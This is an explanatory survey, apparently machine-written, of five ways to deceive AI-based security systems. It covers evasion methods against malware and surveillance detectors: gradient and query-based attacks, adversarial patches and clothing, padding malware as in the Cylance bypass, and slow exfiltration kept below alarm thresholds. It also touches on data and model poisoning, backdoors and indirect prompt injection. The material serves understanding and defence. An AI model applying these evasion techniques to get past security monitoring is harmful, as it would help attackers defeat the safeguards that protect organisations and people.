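# Five Ways to Deceive an AI-Based Security System: Camouflage, Hiding, False Information, Data Poisoning and Algorithmic Poisoning

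## What does it mean to deceive an AI-based security system, and why distinguish five forms?

An AI-based security system uses a trained model to help decide whether something is a threat. Examples include malware scanners, network intrusion detectors, face and voice verification, many surveillance cameras, and software that picks out military vehicles in drone footage. Deceiving such a system means causing it to produce a wrong output that benefits the attacker. Usually, the system fails to raise an alarm about a real threat. Sometimes the attacker wants a false alarm, so that the defenders waste time or ammunition on something that does not exist.

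Attackers can bring this about in five ways, which differ in what they tamper with:

- Camouflage: the attacker changes how a real threat appears, so that the system observes it but scores it as harmless.
- Hiding: the attacker keeps a real threat from producing any observation that the system scores.
- False information: the attacker gives the working system fabricated observations or statements about things that are not so.
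- Data poisoning: the attacker corrupts the examples or labels from which the model learns.
- Algorithmic poisoning: the attacker alters the model, its training procedure, or the code and hardware that run it.

Psychologists mostly use "deceive" to mean fostering a false belief in someone's mind, as Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, but computer scientists have had to widen the term to include machines that hold no beliefs. An attacker can falsify a malware scanner's output, for example, and so mislead the people who rely on it. The term fits algorithmic poisoning least well, since altering a model looks more like sabotage, but it still applies because the owners go on trusting the altered model.

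### From sensor to alarm

The model inside such a system, called the detector, is one of several components. First, a sensor records data such as a camera frame, the bytes of a file or a log of network connections. Software then turns the recording into features, which are numbers that describe it. For a file, these might be its size and the system functions it calls; for a login, the hour, the country and the device. Choosing good features takes knowledge of the field, and Lee, a speaker at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), listed that work among the conditions for machine learning to succeed in cybersecurity. Deep neural networks learn some features directly from raw pixels or bytes.

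The detector computes a score, *s* = *f*(*x*; θ), from the features *x*, where θ is the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how much each feature counts. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of the features, mapped to the range from 0 to 1. A large neural network may have millions of parameters or more, but its output is used in the same way. The system raises an alarm when *s* reaches the operator's chosen threshold, τ, and a person or another program acts on the alarm.

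Training sets the parameters θ. Developers collect examples *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with labels *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, 1 for a threat and 0 for something harmless. An optimisation procedure then adjusts θ in small steps to minimise the average error, (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ; θ), *y*ᵢ), where *L* grows as the score departs from the label. (Some intrusion detectors don't use labels. They train only on ordinary activity and score how far new activity lies from it.) The parameters come to encode whatever regularities separate the two groups of examples, whether or not those regularities are what makes something dangerous, so a threat that lacks them can score low.

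A detector can miss a threat (a false negative) or raise an alarm over something harmless (a false positive). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. As an invented example, suppose a scanner examines a million files a day, of which 100 are malicious, and it catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging one harmless file in a thousand. It will produce about 1,000 false alarms and 95 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten will be real. Lee put false positives first among the problems to solve, and in *Demystifying Deception Technology*, Fraunholz, Duque Anton and colleagues (2018) describe the resulting alarm fatigue in the systems security staff use to monitor events. Operators under that pressure tend to raise the threshold, τ, which makes evasion easier because an attacker only needs a score just below it.

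Many errors involve no attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial causes from natural ones, such as a shift between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Fog, a new camera or a software update can all cause misses. Deception is harder to recognise as a result, because a miss looks the same in the log whatever caused it.

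An attacker's success depends a good deal on what they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's design and parameters and can compute exactly how a change to the input moves the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the output, such as a score or whether an alarm goes off. CSIAC (2022), an information centre of the US Defense Department, adds a "hidden box" for an adversary who cannot even query the system and has to infer what AI the other side uses from how it conducts surveillance. Without white-box access, an attacker can build a proxy, which is their own model for the same task, and work out the deception on that. They then rely on the real detector making similar mistakes, as models trained on similar data often do.

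### One sentence in a consultancy's blog

The five forms come from one sentence in *Is The Hottest Thing In AI Part Of Your Cybersecurity Process?*, a blog post that the consultancy PythiaCyber published in July 2025. The post describes a hypothetical company that uses a model to watch for anomalous system behaviour or problematic employees, and a criminal whose AI anticipates this monitoring. The criminal's side may use camouflage (a snake that blends into its surroundings, a mimicked voice, a patch that masks its wearer), hiding (the Trojan horse), false information (inflatable tanks), bad information injected into the model, or an attack on the model itself. The post labels the last two "data poisoning" and "algorithmic poisoning" but gives no examples of them.

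PythiaCyber defines none of the five terms and cites no case of any of them. It is a practitioner's list, written to persuade security managers that they have a problem, and no standards body has adopted it. Specialists would say "model poisoning" rather than "algorithmic poisoning". The list's one real merit is its breadth. It includes both the inflatable tank and the corrupted training set, and someone who has to protect a working system may face either.

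PythiaCyber's post assumes that the criminals know the model's parameters, a white-box assumption that few outsiders could meet against a commercial product. The post later quotes a Carnegie Mellon paper in which attackers need only access to the target or enough information to build a proxy. PythiaCyber also reassures readers that such deception is expensive, takes talented programmers and is not yet mainstream. It gives no figures, and a cost estimate based on scarce programming talent soon goes out of date. Four months earlier, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that researchers and attackers had demonstrated such attacks under real-world conditions, with steadily growing sophistication and impact. Both statements can be true, since demonstrated attacks may still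 be rare.

### What older theories of deception contribute

Military writers classified camouflage, hiding and false information long before anyone trained a detector. According to Fraunholz and colleagues, security researchers most often use the scheme from J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley's *Cheating* (1982), republished in 1991 as *Cheating and Deception*. Bell and Whaley define deception as the advantageous distortion of perceived reality and say it can be achieved in only two ways, by hiding the real and by showing the false.

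Bell and Whaley divide hiding the real into three varieties. Masking blends a thing into its background, like a tank painted the colour of the desert. Repackaging makes it look like something else, as with the Q-boat, a warship disguised as a small freighter. Dazzling confuses an enemy who already knows the thing is there. When General Patton moved the Third Army north to relieve Bastogne in 1944, his planners could not conceal the radio traffic, so they sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of which existed. Showing the false also has three varieties. Mimicking copies some feature of a real thing, as a duck call does. Inventing creates something new, such as a rubber tank, which is Bell and Whaley's own example. Decoying draws attention away, like a bird that flutters off as if injured to lead a predator from her nest. They argue that showing always involves hiding, because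 a displayed falsehood covers up a truth, but that hiding almost never involves showing.

The inflatable tank in PythiaCyber's list is clearly what Bell and Whaley call invention, but the other categories match less closely. Bell and Whaley's "hiding the real" includes both camouflage and hiding as defined above. Whether a human sentry overlooked a tank or took it for a truck hardly matters, but the distinction matters a great deal for a machine. A better detector might have caught a threat that was observed but scored too low, whereas no improvement to the model would have helped if no observation ever reached it. Masking can be either camouflage or hiding. A painted tank in the middle of a camera frame is camouflage. The Soviet submarine that, in Bell and Whaley's telling, sailed from Murmansk to Cuba directly beneath a merchant ship is closer to hiding, because it gave the American listening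 devices almost nothing of its own to analyse. Bell and Whaley also class Patton's phantom armies as hiding, but they count as false information here because the Germans received fabricated messages.

Rowe and Rothstein (2004) applied a second military scheme to computer security in *Two Taxonomies of Deception for Attacks on Information Systems*. They took nine types of deception from the military writers James Dunnigan and Albert Nofi and scored each from 0 to 10 for its usefulness in attacking or defending a computer system. The types were concealment, camouflage, false and planted information, lies, displays, ruses, demonstrations, feints and insight. For attack, they rated ruses at 10, camouflage at 5, concealment and false information at 2, and displays and lies at 1. For defence, they rated lies at 10 and displays at 6, because users expect a computer's messages to be true and an attacker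 can do little to check an error message.

These numbers are Rowe and Rothstein's own estimates and aren't based on measurements. Learned detectors have also weakened the reasoning behind them. Rowe and Rothstein saw little value in attackers posing as legitimate users because most systems of the time kept only a shallow record of what users did. That reason doesn't apply to a detector trained on months of each employee's behaviour, which an intruder must fool by imitating the employee's habits as well as having the password. They rated displays near the bottom for attackers because defenders "do not care what an attacker looks like". But a system that reacts automatically to its sensors' reports can be manipulated by fabricated ones, which makes them useful to attackers.

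Sources classify the Trojan horse differently. PythiaCyber considers it hiding, while Rowe and Rothstein call it a ruse, their category for getting one's own men into the fortress in disguise. Rowe's *A Taxonomy of Deception in Cyberspace* (2006) gives the malicious extra inside a free download as an example of camouflage. Under the definitions used here, the category depends on the detector. A malicious program is camouflaged if a scanner opens, examines and passes it, and hidden if it travels inside a container the scanner never opens. Rowe also argued that both older schemes are too coarse to plan with. For example, "mimicking" covers both an intruder who pretends to be an administrator and a single decoy computer that pretends to be thousands. He proposed 32 categories drawn from linguistics instead. His criticism applies equally to a list of five, which is less precise but easier to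 use.

The military theorists have little to offer on poisoning. Bell and Whaley, like Dunnigan and Nofi, assume that the opponent's judgement is already formed and ask how to mislead it. Data poisoning and algorithmic poisoning tamper with the judgement itself. The nearest human equivalent would be to bribe a sentry, or to slip false silhouettes into the manual from which sentries learn to recognise aircraft.

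### Four other ways of dividing the field

The relevant literature for those two forms is on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how models learn from data. Its fullest reference scheme is the NIST taxonomy, whose use is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle attacked, and the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge. They describe three families of attack on predictive systems, which include most detectors. Evasion attacks change an input at the time of use so that a trained model errs. Poisoning attacks corrupt the training data or the model, sometimes to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Privacy attacks extract information about the model or its data. For generative systems, they add attacks through prompts. Their index groups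 attacks by the damage done, so model poisoning appears three times, under availability, integrity and the supply chain. PythiaCyber's list classifies attacks only by what the attacker tampered with, so each kind of tampering appears once.

European law has a shorter list. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 15.5*, requires high-risk AI systems to resist unauthorised attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, technical measures must address data poisoning, model poisoning, "adversarial examples or model evasion", and confidentiality attacks. The law firm Lewis Silkin also lists "model flaws" and remarks that the Act does little to explain any of these terms. A draft European standard, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, repeats the list and sets out criteria for judging whether a measure achieves its goal. The Act's "model poisoning"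 is narrower than algorithmic poisoning because it refers to pre-trained components used in training. An attack that altered a finished model on the customer's own server would not count as model poisoning and would fall under the general duty of resilience.

The easiest scheme to remember comes from teaching material by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (2023), in which an adversary makes a system learn, do or reveal the wrong thing. "Learn" covers poisoning of data and parameters, as with a traffic-sign model that reads a stop sign as a speed limit whenever a planted trigger is present. "Do" covers evasion. For example, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy added noise too faint for people to notice to a photograph of a panda, and the model classified it as a gibbon. "Reveal" covers theft. Someone who queries a model often enough can build a duplicate of it,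 and in one experiment researchers reconstructed faces from a trained model well enough for human observers to match them to the right person more than 80% of the time.

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a Chinese military scheme with three targets: data, algorithms and computing power. PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, recommends attacking all three at once. Attacks on data use junk data, corrupted examples, and coatings or emitters that make one vehicle look like another on radar and heat sensors. Attacks on algorithms exploit a model's weak spots with crafted inputs. Attacks on computing power range from missile strikes on data centres to floods of electromagnetic noise that tie up the enemy's processors. The "data" category therefore covers camouflage, false information and data poisoning. The attacks on algorithms exploit the model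 from outside, unlike PythiaCyber's "algorithmic poisoning", which changes it from within.

The terms correspond only roughly:

| Form | NIST | EU AI Act, Art. 15(5) | Carnegie Mellon | Chinese military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | Evasion | Adversarial examples, model evasion | Do | Data (altered signatures); algorithms (crafted inputs) |
| Hiding | No entry | No entry | No entry | No separate entry |
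| False information | Indirect prompt injection, for language models | No entry | Do, in part | Data (junk data, false signals) |
| Data poisoning | Data poisoning | Data poisoning | Learn | Data (corrupted examples) |
| Algorithmic poisoning | Model poisoning | Model poisoning (pre-trained components) | Learn | Backdoor insertion, among "soft-kill" techniques |
| Outside the five | Privacy attacks | Confidentiality attacks, model flaws | Reveal | Computing power |

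The three schemes that grew out of machine learning have no place for hiding, because they classify attacks on models, and a threat that never reaches the model has not attacked it. But the operator has still failed to see the threat. The schemes cover false information only slightly better. Its clearest counterpart in the NIST index is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material that a language model reads and the model treats the text as an instruction. This is a special case of false information and does not include decoys such as the rubber tank.

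PythiaCyber's list omits the theft of models and training data, as well as attacks that exhaust or destroy the computers. This is defensible in a list of deceptions, because neither makes a detector wrong about what it observes. But theft often helps an attacker carry out a deception later. An attacker who copies a black-box detector by querying it gains something close to white-box access, and can test attacks on the copy without setting off alarms.

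### AI as the tool and AI as the target

Writers on this subject use "AI-enabled deception" in two senses, and PythiaCyber's post switches between them. In one, AI is the attacker's tool, as when a cloned voice persuades a bank clerk to release money. In the other, AI is the target, and the attacker may not need AI at all. For instance, stickers can make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, another of the Software Engineering Institute's examples. National-security writers call operations against AI systems "counter-AI", a term used by a former CIA official in The Cipher Brief's *Counter-AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*. Both senses apply when an attacker uses a cloned voice against an automatic voice-verification system. All five forms concern AI as the target, whatever tools the attacker uses.

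AI tools help such an attacker in two main ways. Generative models can imitate a particular person's voice, face or prose from samples, which used to take a gifted impersonator. Optimisation automates the search for a disguise that works. The Carnegie Mellon paper that PythiaCyber quotes describes this search as the reverse of ordinary training. In training, a developer adjusts the parameters θ until the model scores a fixed set of examples correctly. The attacker instead keeps θ fixed and adjusts the input *x* until its score falls below τ, while ensuring that the altered input still does its harmful work. The paper also recommends that the attacker then test the result against models not used in the search, just as a developer tests a model on examples it has not seen.

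Deceiving an AI system is different from an AI system deceiving people. Liu and colleagues built software agents that chose routes that kept several destinations plausible, and the 69 people who watched them inferred the true goal less reliably than with an honest agent. Defenders also deceive attackers, using decoy servers and fake files to lure intruders into wasting effort. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) surveys this field. Bell and Whaley's categories apply to those decoys as well as to rubber tanks, which is why much of the security literature that cites them is about tricking the attacker.

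## How does camouflage make a threat look harmless?

Camouflage leaves a threat's function alone and changes its features until the detector's score falls below the alarm threshold, τ. Machine-learning researchers write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. For a threat with features *x*, the attacker looks for the change *d* that will

minimise ‖*d*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *d*; θ) < τ, with the altered threat still working.

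Here ‖*d*‖ measures the size of the change, such as the number of features altered or the total distance by which pixel values move. A small change takes little effort and is less likely to stop the threat from working or be noticed by a person. Many attackers instead fix a limit on the size of *d* and push the score as low as that limit allows. The extra margin below the detection threshold helps them if the real detector differs slightly from the one they studied.

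Effective camouflage is often possible because of what the detector learned in training. Suppose many harmless programs contain the text of a well-known company's licence agreement. A scanner trained on them may give a lower threat score to any file containing that text, including malware to which an attacker has added it.

### How attackers find the change

With white-box access, an attacker can compute the gradient, a list of slopes showing how fast the score rises as each feature increases. Moving each feature a little against its slope lowers the score. In the simplest detector, a weighted sum, the slopes are the weights. Suppose a malicious app's sum is 1.2 above the threshold, and the app lacks three features with weights of −0.5, −0.4 and −0.4. Adding all three brings the sum to 0.1 below the threshold.

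Images have so many features that an attacker needs to change each one only slightly. If a picture has 100,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, then shifting every value by 0.01 against the sign of its weight lowers the weighted sum by 1, though no single pixel changes noticeably. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's fast gradient sign method, which made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, takes one such step. A deep network is not a simple weighted sum of its inputs, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

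An attacker who can only submit inputs has to find by trial and error which changes make a threat look harmless. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) do this for Android malware with a genetic algorithm. It starts from a population of differently modified apps, picks the one with the lowest score, alters some of its modifications at random, mixes in others from the population and tries again. They allowed 40 queries per app. Keeping the number low matters because a defender may notice someone who submits thousands of nearly identical files.

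Attackers who cannot query the target at all have to compute the change on a proxy model and rely on it to work against the real detector too. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. The researchers trained a small network that sorted pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten classes with 73% accuracy. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, varying what the attacker knew.

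| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Design and every parameter | 8% |
| Design and training data | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Even the worst-informed attacker reduced the classifier's accuracy to close to the 10% expected from random guessing. When the researchers blurred the training images for that attacker's proxy model, as if the two sides had different cameras, accuracy recovered only to 20%. They warn that the network was simple and that results vary from case to case. The attacker could also change the pixels directly, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

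### Why real objects and programs restrict the change

Altering the pixels of a surveillance feed would mean breaking into the camera system, as *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) notes. An attacker on the outside can only alter the person, vehicle or program itself and leave the sensor and software to turn the result into numbers. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, use "problem space" for the world of actual objects and "feature space" for the lists of numbers that describe them. Let *z* be the object and φ the conversion into features, so that *x* = φ(*z*). The attacker then chooses a sequence of transformations, *T*, that will

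minimise *f*(φ(*T*(*z*)); θ), where φ(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + *d* + η.

The extra term, η, stands for side-effect features. To add an innocent-looking function call, for instance, the attacker must also supply its parameters and import the code it depends on, and some of these additions may raise the score. In an example from Scano and colleagues, disguising one suspicious feature adds another to the app that exactly cancels the benefit.

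Pierazzi and colleagues' formulation puts four limits on *T*, the attacker's changes to an object. Only some changes are available. For example, the attacker may be able to add code but not remove it. The altered object has to keep its essential properties, so malware must still do its damage. It should look plausible to a person who inspects it. The changes also have to survive any clean-up before detection, such as image compression, which can erase fine patterns, or the removal of code that never runs.

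Pierazzi and colleagues prove that such an attack can succeed only if some permitted change *d* to the features works in feature space. Finding such a *d* is not enough, because it may not correspond to any object that anyone could build. Success is certain only if the attacker can also produce every permitted change in the features exactly. Someone editing an image file pixel by pixel can do this, but someone editing a program seldom can.

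A printed pattern has to work from angles and in light that its maker does not control. Designers therefore lower the average score over many simulated views:

minimise the average over *c* of *f*(φ(*r*(*p*, *c*)); θ),

where *p* is the pattern, *c* is a combination of angle, distance, light and background, and *r* renders the scene. They also keep to colours that a printer can reproduce. A pattern that has to do tolerably well from everywhere will usually be weaker from any one position than a pattern made for that position alone.

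### Printed patterns against person detectors

A person detector proposes many boxes in a frame and scores how likely each one is to contain a person. To hide someone wearing a patch, an attacker has to bring the score of every box around them below the detection threshold. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé attempted this in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) by optimising one patch pasted onto every person in a set of training images. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports that the patch also worked against YOLO, a widely used detector, when printed on paper. The survey describes another patch that can sit anywhere in the image, away from the objects it affects. That patch cut YOLO's mean average precision, a combined measure of finding and correctly labelling objects, from 65.70% to 0.02%.

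Authors in this field say that a patch "hides" its wearer, but under the definitions used here it is camouflage.

A flat patch stops working once the wearer turns round. Later designers printed the pattern on T-shirts, then tiled it across whole garments so that part of it always faced the camera, and eventually made it resemble ordinary camouflage cloth. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), some of whom are at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, built the pattern from small tiles so that they could refine local details and their arrangement separately. They optimised it on rendered 3D scenes with varied viewpoints, scales, lighting and backgrounds, then made the clothes and tested them at several distances and angles.

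In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested one outfit in the physical world against Faster R-CNN, a detector design from 2015. The outfit fooled the undefended detector 96.06% of the time and nine defended versions more than 64.84% of the time. The researchers chose clothes after noticing that defences against patches failed when the patch was made larger. A static outfit may fail against a newer or different detector that doesn't make the same mistakes as Faster R-CNN.

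Angle still matters too. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The printed patches worked best from directly in front, and the paper describes the results from 30 degrees to either side as merely acceptable. Twenty trials is a small number, so if a patch succeeds in 18 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

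### Malware padded with harmless content

Unlike an object seen by a camera, whose appearance changes with light and angle, a file reaches the scanner exactly as the attacker made it. The attacker must disguise the file without breaking the program, and the Windows file format makes this easier. As Ponte, Gibert and colleagues explain in *EXE-Bench* (2026), a program can carry extra bytes at its end, which Windows ignores when it loads the program. A scanner that examines files without running them may still compute features from those bytes, so the attacker can fill the space with material from harmless programs and leave every malicious instruction unchanged.

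The best-known case involved CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built around a neural network. In July 2019 the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber disclosed that it could get malware past the product by appending text from a video game. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution*, Skylight found that the product missed almost 90% of 384 altered malicious programs, including all of the top ten for May 2019. A vulnerability notice, CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives the reported rate as about 85% and adds that Cylance's internal tests found 50%. Even at 50%, an attacker would need about two attempts on average.

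The product had a mechanism for recognising trusted programs, and its scores depended too heavily on particular strings of text. Skylight identified these strings and found that the same ones worked on most of the files it tried. In the notation above, a single *d* worked for most values of *x*, so an unskilled attacker could reuse it without any computation.

Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July and released a fix three days later. The fix added checks for tampering, reduced the model's dependence on any one feature and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected it to stop the published strings from working but thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for other strings to work. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), in an update of 7 September, reports that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

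Simple padding is no longer the strongest method. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) compares it with MalwareTotal, a program that learns by trial and reward which combination of changes to make to a file, including changes to its header and signature. In tests by MalwareTotal's developers, inserting sections of harmless content got past two commercial antivirus products 17.33% and 14.93% of the time, while MalwareTotal got past them 92.63% and 98.52% of the time. The developers had an interest in the older method doing poorly, but the gap is large.

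Attacks that use precise gradients can do worse than crude imitation of harmless files if the proxy represents files differently from the target. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) reports that white-box gradient attacks evaded its proxy only 0.3% of the time, and attributes this to a mismatch between feature spaces. Adding eight harmless sections and eight sets of imported functions evaded the proxy 50.8% of the time. Most of the benefit came from the sections, since adding two sections alone achieved 39.0%, while adding two sets of imports alone achieved 2.9%.

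How well camouflage works also depends on the detector. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same data and attacked each with increasingly large changes, from a few altered bytes to megabytes of inserted content. Models that use features designed by specialists generally held up better than deep networks that read raw bytes. Most of those networks performed well only just after deployment. This goes against the common assumption that models learn better features than specialists design.

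#### Does the disguised program still work?

Pierazzi and colleagues tried to guarantee that malware would still run after being altered to evade detection. They cut pieces of code out of harmless Android apps and transplanted them into malicious ones, behind conditions that are always false, so that the new code affects the detector's features but never executes. Their dataset contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, and their target was DREBIN, a detector that computes a weighted sum of features such as permissions and web addresses. Every app they successfully generated evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version of it, but this result excludes apps on which their transplantation tool crashed. They checked that the altered apps worked by installing and starting them on an emulator.

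Scano and colleagues later ran the released code on 100 apps. The code produced only four altered apps against DREBIN, and none worked when launched. They traced the failure to an incompatibility between the always-false conditions and the transplantation tool. After they fixed it, the apps built but still would not run. After a second repair, all 50 apps in a sample ran without crashing, and 32 made the same system calls as the originals (the paper's text says 38). The age of the research code may explain some of these failures, but a success rate based only on whether an app installs clearly overstates how often the attack works.

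Their own method makes smaller changes. It evaded DREBIN every time, altering one feature on average, and evaded the hardened version every time, altering 6.2 on average. It increased file size by 0.17%, compared with 23.87% for the repaired transplantation attack. In a sample of 50 altered apps, 46 behaved as before. On VirusTotal, a service that runs many commercial scanners on each file, the changes cut the number of detections by about half, though the scanner on a particular victim's device may still detect the file.

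### Intrusions that imitate normal activity

An intruder inside a network can disguise actions in much the same way, by staying close to the ordinary activity that an intrusion detector was trained on. Pierazzi and colleagues mention a mathematical version of this idea by Biggio and colleagues. The attacker's optimisation penalises any *x* + *d* that falls where the training data are sparse, so that the solution resembles real harmless examples as well as scoring below τ.

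The main drawback of camouflage for an attacker is that it is slow. Suppose an employee uploads an average of 200 megabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 50, and the detector raises an alarm above 350. An intruder who has taken over the account wants to steal 6 gigabytes. Sending it all at once would set off the alarm, so the intruder tops up each day's total to 300 megabytes, and the theft takes about 60 days. A second detector that adds up uploads over 30 days would easily catch this, because the total would be about 9,000 megabytes instead of the usual 6,000, with a standard deviation of only about 270 if each day's uploads are independent. The intruder therefore has to imitate normal behaviour on every timescale and every feature that the defender monitors, usually without knowing which ones they are.

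Programs can imitate normal behaviour too. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attack by Rosenberg and colleagues on detectors that read the sequence of system functions a running program calls. The attack inserts extra calls that have valid parameters but no effect, leaving the original calls and their results unchanged. Pierazzi and colleagues object that the insertions leave traces a simple rule could find, and that an analyst watching the program run could filter out the useless calls. In a 2019 notice on Cylance, CERT suggested that detectors of network traffic remained relatively easy to deceive, citing "some evidence" but giving no success rate.

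### Cloned voices and synthetic faces

To fool an identity check, an impostor has to raise the system's score instead of lowering it. The system compares a new voice or face with a stored one and accepts it if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A generative model can learn a person's voice from recordings and produce new sentences in it, and similar models can produce faces. The attacker does not need access to the verification system, because a good imitation reproduces the characteristics that any such system has to measure. To counter this, many systems use a liveness check, which looks for signs that a real person is in front of the sensor.

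Attackers can also exploit the verifier's particular mistakes. Pierazzi and colleagues' catalogue of attacks includes printed eyeglass frames that make face recognition misidentify the wearer, whom other people can still recognise. The designers used smooth colour transitions so that the frames would pass for ordinary glasses, but the attack was unreliable when the lighting or the distance from the camera changed.

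Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested the opposite aim with voices, where a speaker wants to avoid recognition. Their system identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82% of the time. A disturbance too faint for a listener to notice, optimised to fool speech transcription rather than speaker recognition, reduced this to 70%. Adding ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate, which a listener would not notice, reduced accuracy significantly. The crude methods took less effort and were more effective than the optimised disturbance, but they were easier to detect afterwards.

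Zhang and colleagues also cite FAKEBOB, a 2021 method that needs only queries. It succeeded in 34–68% of tests when the attack had to transfer to another model, and in 70–100% when a loudspeaker played the sound to a microphone. They caution that such experiments usually place the loudspeaker and microphone side by side in a quiet room. When they sent clips over a real radio link, static ruined the automatic transcription of both altered and unaltered recordings. None of these figures covers cloned voices, which are more likely to survive a noisy line because they do not depend on a faint disturbance.

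### How far laboratory success carries over

In their main experiment, on aerial surveillance, Zhang and colleagues attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet as it drove through scrub and desert. Conditions favored the attackers, who had full knowledge of the three detection models. When the researchers added the patches to the footage digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches interfered with detection at low altitude, for example by making a model report one Jeep as two objects, but the effect disappeared above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

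They conclude that a patch would have to be the size of a football field to work at the distances of military surveillance, and that such attacks pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. They also calculate that even if a patch succeeded in 99% of video frames, the system would still correctly identify a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average, which is often enough to track it. But successive frames look alike, so the correct identifications would probably come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

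The argument that distance blurs a disguise is strong for a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet but much weaker for an attack drone, which has to approach its target. It doesn't apply to software, where nothing blurs the disguise before it reaches the detector. Consistent with this, the Cylance bypass and MalwareTotal's reported results both involved commercial scanners. Physical attacks have occasionally worked on commercial systems too. According to Infobae's Spanish version of an article from *The Economist*, stickers on a road made a Tesla's driving software steer into the oncoming lane.

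Zhang and colleagues also argue that a patch designed to fool a camera would not fool radar, so a system that combines sensors should be harder to deceive. They qualify this with the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Two of the car's three kinds of sensor failed to detect her correctly, even though no one was attacking the system.

### The striped trucks of 2026

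In late May and early June 2026, photographs appeared online of Russian military trucks with bold white markings over their dark green paint. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) identified the trucks as Ural and KAMAZ models. Some had zebra-like stripes and others had leaf-like swirls, and both patterns extended over the wheels and tyres. Ukraine was then using drones to attack supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Some of these drones use AI to find targets.

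The most common explanation is that painted vehicles no longer resemble the images on which the classifier was trained. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution". *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his own group, the Radionavigation Laboratory, repeats the point. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that military models have to be narrow, since a model trained on military buses should not also detect school buses. A change of paint is presumably more likely to make a narrow model miss a vehicle.

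Painting stripes on a truck because no truck has had them before differs from using the optimised patterns described above. The designer of adversarial clothing computes *d* from the gradient of a detector or a proxy, and can measure in advance how far the score falls. The person painting the truck chooses *d* without reference to *f*, so the score may fall, stay the same or rise. Nothing in the reports indicates that the Russian patterns were optimised, although a photograph alone couldn't rule it out.

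A model can also detect an object that is unfamiliar to it. None of the three models in RAND's experiment had a category for Jeeps, and two were not designed for the desert. Without patches, all three still located the Jeep in most frames, although one often labelled it a building. A wrong label might save a truck from a drone that attacks only what it classifies as a military vehicle.

Critics of the paint object that infrared cameras may not register the pattern, especially at longer wavelengths. According to an expert comment in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, on how the drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint itself reduces the truck's heat signature. The stripes also make a truck far more conspicuous to people,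 and Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike. But an operator who supervises several drones may look only at the objects the software has flagged, so the paint could still help during the search even if it would fool nobody who saw the truck.

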